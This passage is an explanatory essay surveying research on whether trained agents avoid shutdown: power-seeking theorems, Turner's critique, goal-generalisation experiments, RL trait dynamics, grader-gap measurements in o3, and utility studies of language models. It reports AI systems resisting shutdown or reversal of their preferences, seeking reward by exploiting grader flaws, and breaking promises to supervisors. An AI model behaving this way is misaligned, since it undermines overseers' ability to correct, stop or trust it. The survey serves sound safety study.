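For example, suppose a network has one output for each of the five moves in Montezuma's Revenge, and plays the move with the highest output. Engineers initialize it by drawing the weights that feed each output independently from the same distribution. Before training, each move is equally likely to have the highest output on a given screen, so about one network in five will choose "down". We can rely on this because we know the engineers drew the weights in a way that treats the moves alike. Training then reinforces some moves more than others, which breaks the symmetry between them.

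### Goals that fit the training record

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that the agent learns a goal during training, represent that goal as a reward function, and permute it. This reward function may differ from the one the engineers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in training were optimal.

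CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through levels to reach a coin, shows how such a set can contain more than one kind of goal. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end both fit the training data. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a state it has never seen, where it can shut down or do something else. They assume that:

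- the shutdown state is also new to the agent;
- the agent can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training;
- no state has a negative reward;
- the agent is patient enough for the following argument to work.

Let T be the reward for shutting down, which the agent receives once. Let r be the reward of another state that the agent can keep returning to, and let V be the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted. The agent is patient enough if V is greater than 1. If shutting down is optimal, T must be at least rV, and therefore at least r. Now swap T and r. Shutting down is worth r, while returning to the other state is worth TV. As long as T isn't zero,

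$$TV>T\geq r$$

so the agent should stay on. Each state with V above 1 provides a separate swap. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit inside the compatible set makes avoiding shutdown at least as good.

The number n depends on the discount factor γ. If the agent arrives at a state after d steps and can then stay there, V is γ^(d − 1)/(1 − γ). Only states one step away count at γ = 1/2, but states up to 22 steps away count at γ = 0.9.

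The assumption about negative rewards matters too. Suppose every state, including shutdown, gives the agent a reward of −0.1. At γ = 0.9, staying on forever gives a total of −1, while shutting down gives −0.1 once. Because the rewards are equal, every permutation of them is the same goal, which favours shutdown.

Permuting the rewards of unseen states can also make a goal incompatible with training. Suppose the agent could have switched itself off at any time during training and never did. Shutdown is then an unseen state, but a goal that gave it an enormous reward would be incompatible with training, because an agent with that goal would have used the switch. Swapping that reward onto shutdown would therefore turn a compatible goal into an incompatible one. The claim that permutation preserves compatibility holds if the agent could not have reached the unseen states at any point during training.

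If developers had instead trained the agent to shut down on request, the theorem wouldn't apply, because it covers only agents whose training never included the shutdown state.

### How the goal is drawn

Most of these assumptions concern the environment. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal at random, "uniformly drawn from the training-compatible goal set", so that they can get from the count to the conclusion that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown. This assumption is an explicit prior over goals, which readers of the earlier theorems had to supply themselves.

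The assumption can't literally hold, because doubling every reward leaves the optimal actions unchanged. The compatible set therefore has no upper limit on rewards and, like the set of all goals, no uniform prior. But the argument still works under a much weaker assumption, that once we hold the rewards of the training states fixed, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of any of the n other states doesn't change the probabilities. The equivalence between counts and exchangeable priors then applies to just those n + 1 states.

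This assumes less than giving equal weight to every permutation of a designer's goal. Training has ruled out the goals that fit the record badly, and the remaining ones earn exactly the same reward, so training might seem unable to select among them.

For some agents, counting permuted reward functions equally doesn't assume a prior over goals. Suppose an agent keeps a table of estimated rewards for each state, initially filled with independent random numbers from one distribution, and plans using those estimates. Training corrects the entries for states the agent visits and leaves the others alone. The estimates for unvisited states are therefore still independent draws from the same distribution, which makes them exchangeable, so counting their permutations equally gives a sound forecast.

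A neural network uses the same weights to process every screen, rather than storing a separate number for each state. A change that helps with one screen therefore affects many others, including screens that never appeared in training. That is why networks can add numbers that weren't in their training data, even though counting the functions that fit that data predicts they will fail. The reward doesn't determine behaviour in new states, but the architecture, the order of training and the starting weights still can.

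Turner made a similar objection to Krakovna in 2023, using a network trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 area. Turner had predicted that in new mazes the mouse would tend to head for the top right and look harder for cheese once there, and it did. Most reward functions that fit the training record assign unrelated numbers to new mazes. If training drew from them with equal weights, this behaviour would have been extremely unlikely.

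Krakovna agreed that we can't tell from the compatible set how a network will generalise, but thought we could still use it to predict power-seeking. She expected that motivations which developed because they led to reward would usually benefit from some power-seeking. That may be right, but her argument is about those particular motivations and doesn't depend on weighting the reward functions equally.

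### Mazes with two goals to choose from

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come close to testing equal weights directly. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They gave 12 agents one goal each and 96 agents two goals in succession. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, with 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs.

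If an agent has only been trained to find a red cross, its rewards don't favour a blue cross over a red diamond. "Go to crosses" and "go to red things" both fit its training. If we gave them equal weight, we would expect agents to split evenly, but shape generally influenced their choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature, and the colour black had the weakest.

Training history also mattered. Agents trained in two stages kept some preference for features of the first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals did share a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences significantly. Brown and Young also built a model with a few internal variables that predicts an agent's choices from its training history, including for kinds of training not used to fit it. So at least in these mazes, we can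 estimate the weights from evidence instead of assuming them.

The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to give every object a single score for that agent. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores predicted which object the agent chose more often. This supports Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that an agent can learn something like a goal. The evidence against equal weights is that the same features had more influence across many agents. Consistency isn't evidence about equal weights, because an agent with randomly drawn rewards would be consistent too.

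The symmetry between red and blue did survive. The agents received images as separate red, green and blue channels, so red and blue objects differed only in which channel they occupied. Brown and Young therefore left blue goals out of the second stage, expecting the results to mirror those for red. Equal weights are reasonable for that swap because nothing in the network or the training process distinguishes the two colours. We have no such argument for swapping a colour with a shape, and we would need one for swapping shutdown with another state.

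### Turner's later view of the theorems

Turner already doubted that trained agents optimise their reward functions by the time he and Tadepalli published their theorem. In a footnote, they say they use "reward function" loosely to describe a trained agent's goals. In the usual training methods, the reward determines how the network's weights change. This may produce an agent that does well in training, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will pursue reward in new situations.

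In his 2023 exchange with Krakovna, Turner wanted to distinguish the signal that engineers use to update a network from whatever aims the network ends up with. Calling both "reward functions" or "goals" encourages people to assume that the first becomes the second. He regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking theorems and said he sometimes imagined retracting one or both papers.

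Krakovna replied that she hadn't assumed the learned goal would match the training reward, and that utility functions were still the best formal description of goals available. Another participant added that an agent can behave optimally for some reward function without storing one. Turner accepted that we can nearly always find a reward function that fits behaviour afterwards, but objected that drawing one at random from the compatible set had been a poor way to predict behaviour in advance. He still expected agents with real-world goals to seek power in many cases, but he didn't think the theorem gave a valid reason to expect it.

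In 2024 he went further, writing that the prominent counting arguments for scheming provide roughly no evidence that it will arise from ordinary language-model training with some light human feedback. He joked that his own two papers qualified him to recognise irrelevant counting arguments. He excluded systems deliberately trained to act as autonomous agents, and he wasn't claiming that alignment is easy. He thought a better argument would have to count settings of a network's weights instead of functions or goals, since many settings can produce the same behaviour. It would also have to account for the network's internal symmetries.

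His distinction between rewards and goals weakens some of the results more than others. The 2021 theorem applies only to an agent that acts optimally for a reward function, and Krakovna and Kramar assume an agent that has learned a goal in the form of a reward function. Retargetability requires only that the agent's behaviour changes in the right way when we permute the reward used in training. That could be true of a system with no goal, and engineers could check it by retraining a small system with permuted rewards. But even if the behaviour did change that way, the share of permutations that lead to power-seeking wouldn't be a probability until we had weights for the permutations.

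### How traits spread during training

Measurements of current training methods give some idea of what those weights depend on. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use George Price's equation for how natural selection changes a trait's average in a population. Here the population is a model's possible answers, and training makes some more likely and others less likely.

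Let s be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The trait's average level then changes by

$$\Delta T=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\text{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

because ω has an average of 1. "Cov" stands for covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability. For example, if 20 per cent of answers have the trait and a training step makes each of these 1.5 times as likely, the level rises by 10 percentage points to 30 per cent. The number of different answers that could have the trait doesn't appear in the equation, except through how likely the model already is to give them.

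A trait that doesn't affect the reward can therefore still spread if it often occurs together with something that does. Soubki and colleagues built a small artificial example with 8,192 possible prompt-answer pairs, in which the reward depended only on an answer's quality. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany good answers and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones, but a trait that no answer had could not spread.

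They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. They varied the share of correct suggestions from 10 to 90 per cent across runs. They measured how strongly wrong suggestions influenced the model on 512 test questions, and the equation closely matched the changes.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea to larger-scale training. It concerns models that have already learned from example answers and then go through reinforcement learning. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the model's attempts and has an average advantage Ā in reward over the group, its log-weight in the model grows per batch in proportion to πĀ. When attempts with the behaviour score g standard deviations above those without it, Ā is g(1 − π), because the group average includes both kinds. The growth is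 then proportional to

$$g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

A behaviour that starts in half of all attempts will at first grow about 25 times as fast as one that starts in 1 per cent of them, even if both have the same advantage. In the report's data from 318 training runs, starting frequency helped predict which behaviours a model ended up with, although reinforcement learning can change their frequency dramatically. Combining starting frequency with the reward advantage gave more accurate predictions.

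These results are evidence against using equal weights as a general rule for language models. Two behaviours that we could swap in a mathematical argument will usually differ in how often the model already produces them, how they relate to reward, or both. But the experiments concern traits such as following a wrong hint, and they don't show whether the goals that training favours would lead a model to resist shutdown.

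Training can also overcome a low starting probability. *Physics of RL* analyses a mathematical toy model of when reinforcement learning favours reasoning about how to get reward over habits that earn reward without such reasoning. In that model, sufficiently varied training can make the reasoning dominant, however unlikely it is at the start, and each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires about the same proportional increase in variety. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), co-written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Researchers could use such measurements to replace an assumed prior with an estimated one, at least for traits they know how to recognise.

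### Pleasing the grader

A goal of doing what users want and a goal of doing what the grader rewards can both fit the same training record, since graders usually reward what users want. To tell these goals apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents indicated that graders prefer a certain style of code and that another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

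They then measured how often each copy used that style. If the first copy used it 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the "grader gap" would be 50 points. A model that followed neither authority would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the other authority instead of the grader would have a negative gap.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. When neither authority was a grader, the gaps stayed comparatively flat and close to zero. The method also gave sensible results on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its average gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

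In this run, training increasingly favoured one of the two goals, which is evidence against giving them equal weight. The result may not apply to other training runs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. That could reflect a real difference in training or a limitation of the replication. Either way, we can't assume that the weights we give these goals for one model also apply to another.

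A model that aims to please its grader isn't necessarily safe or dangerous. It might accept shutdown if it believed graders reward this and resist if it believed the opposite. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of dependence in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. The model's beliefs about what graders reward affected its honesty much more in a version from late in training than in an early one.

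### Do different models end up wanting the same things?

If training drew each model's values independently and with equal weights, two models would share few values except by chance. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They used the answers to estimate how much utility each model assigned to each outcome.

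If the utilities of 500 outcomes were randomly permuted, the correlation between two models would average zero and would usually fall between about -0.09 and 0.09. Mazeika and colleagues found that correlations rose substantially as models became larger, across different model families. They suggest that this is because developers train their models on much of the same data.

This is strong evidence against independent, equally weighted draws. The content of the models' preferences also makes it implausible that they all share the result of a single random draw, which agreement alone couldn't rule out. Mazeika and colleagues rated the outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. If utilities were randomly assigned to outcomes, their expected correlation with any such rating would be zero. Instead, models moderately favoured non-coercive power, and the more capable ones tended to dislike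 coercive power.

The experiment closest to shutdown measured models' preferences about having their own preferences changed. The researchers added outcomes in which a model would come to reverse one of its current preferences, and found that larger models were more averse to reversals of strong preferences. They point out that this doesn't show models actively resisting such changes. The result also doesn't settle the question of equal weights. Agents with very different goals would dislike losing them, so we would expect this result under many priors, including Gallow's random desires.

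All of these results come from stated choices by models available in early 2025. Models may not act the way they answer a questionnaire, although on open-ended questions the largest models picked the option with their highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Training can also produce a wide spread of outcomes. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a small language model choose its own reward, from 0 to 9, for each answer it gave. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order. The results differed every time and included a model that claimed human-like feelings, a party loyalist and one that described itself as the Guardian Angel of China. This shows that training didn't determine a single outcome, but it isn't evidence that every persona was equally likely. If there are thousands of possible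 personas, 60 different results are unsurprising even when some personas are many times as likely as others.

Agreement between models does not make their shared values safe either. In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Agreement also changes how failures combine. As in the model of designers' mistakes, ten independent agents are much more likely than one to include an agent that resists shutdown. If all ten share the same goal, the chance of any resistance is no higher than for a single agent, but all ten would resist at once.
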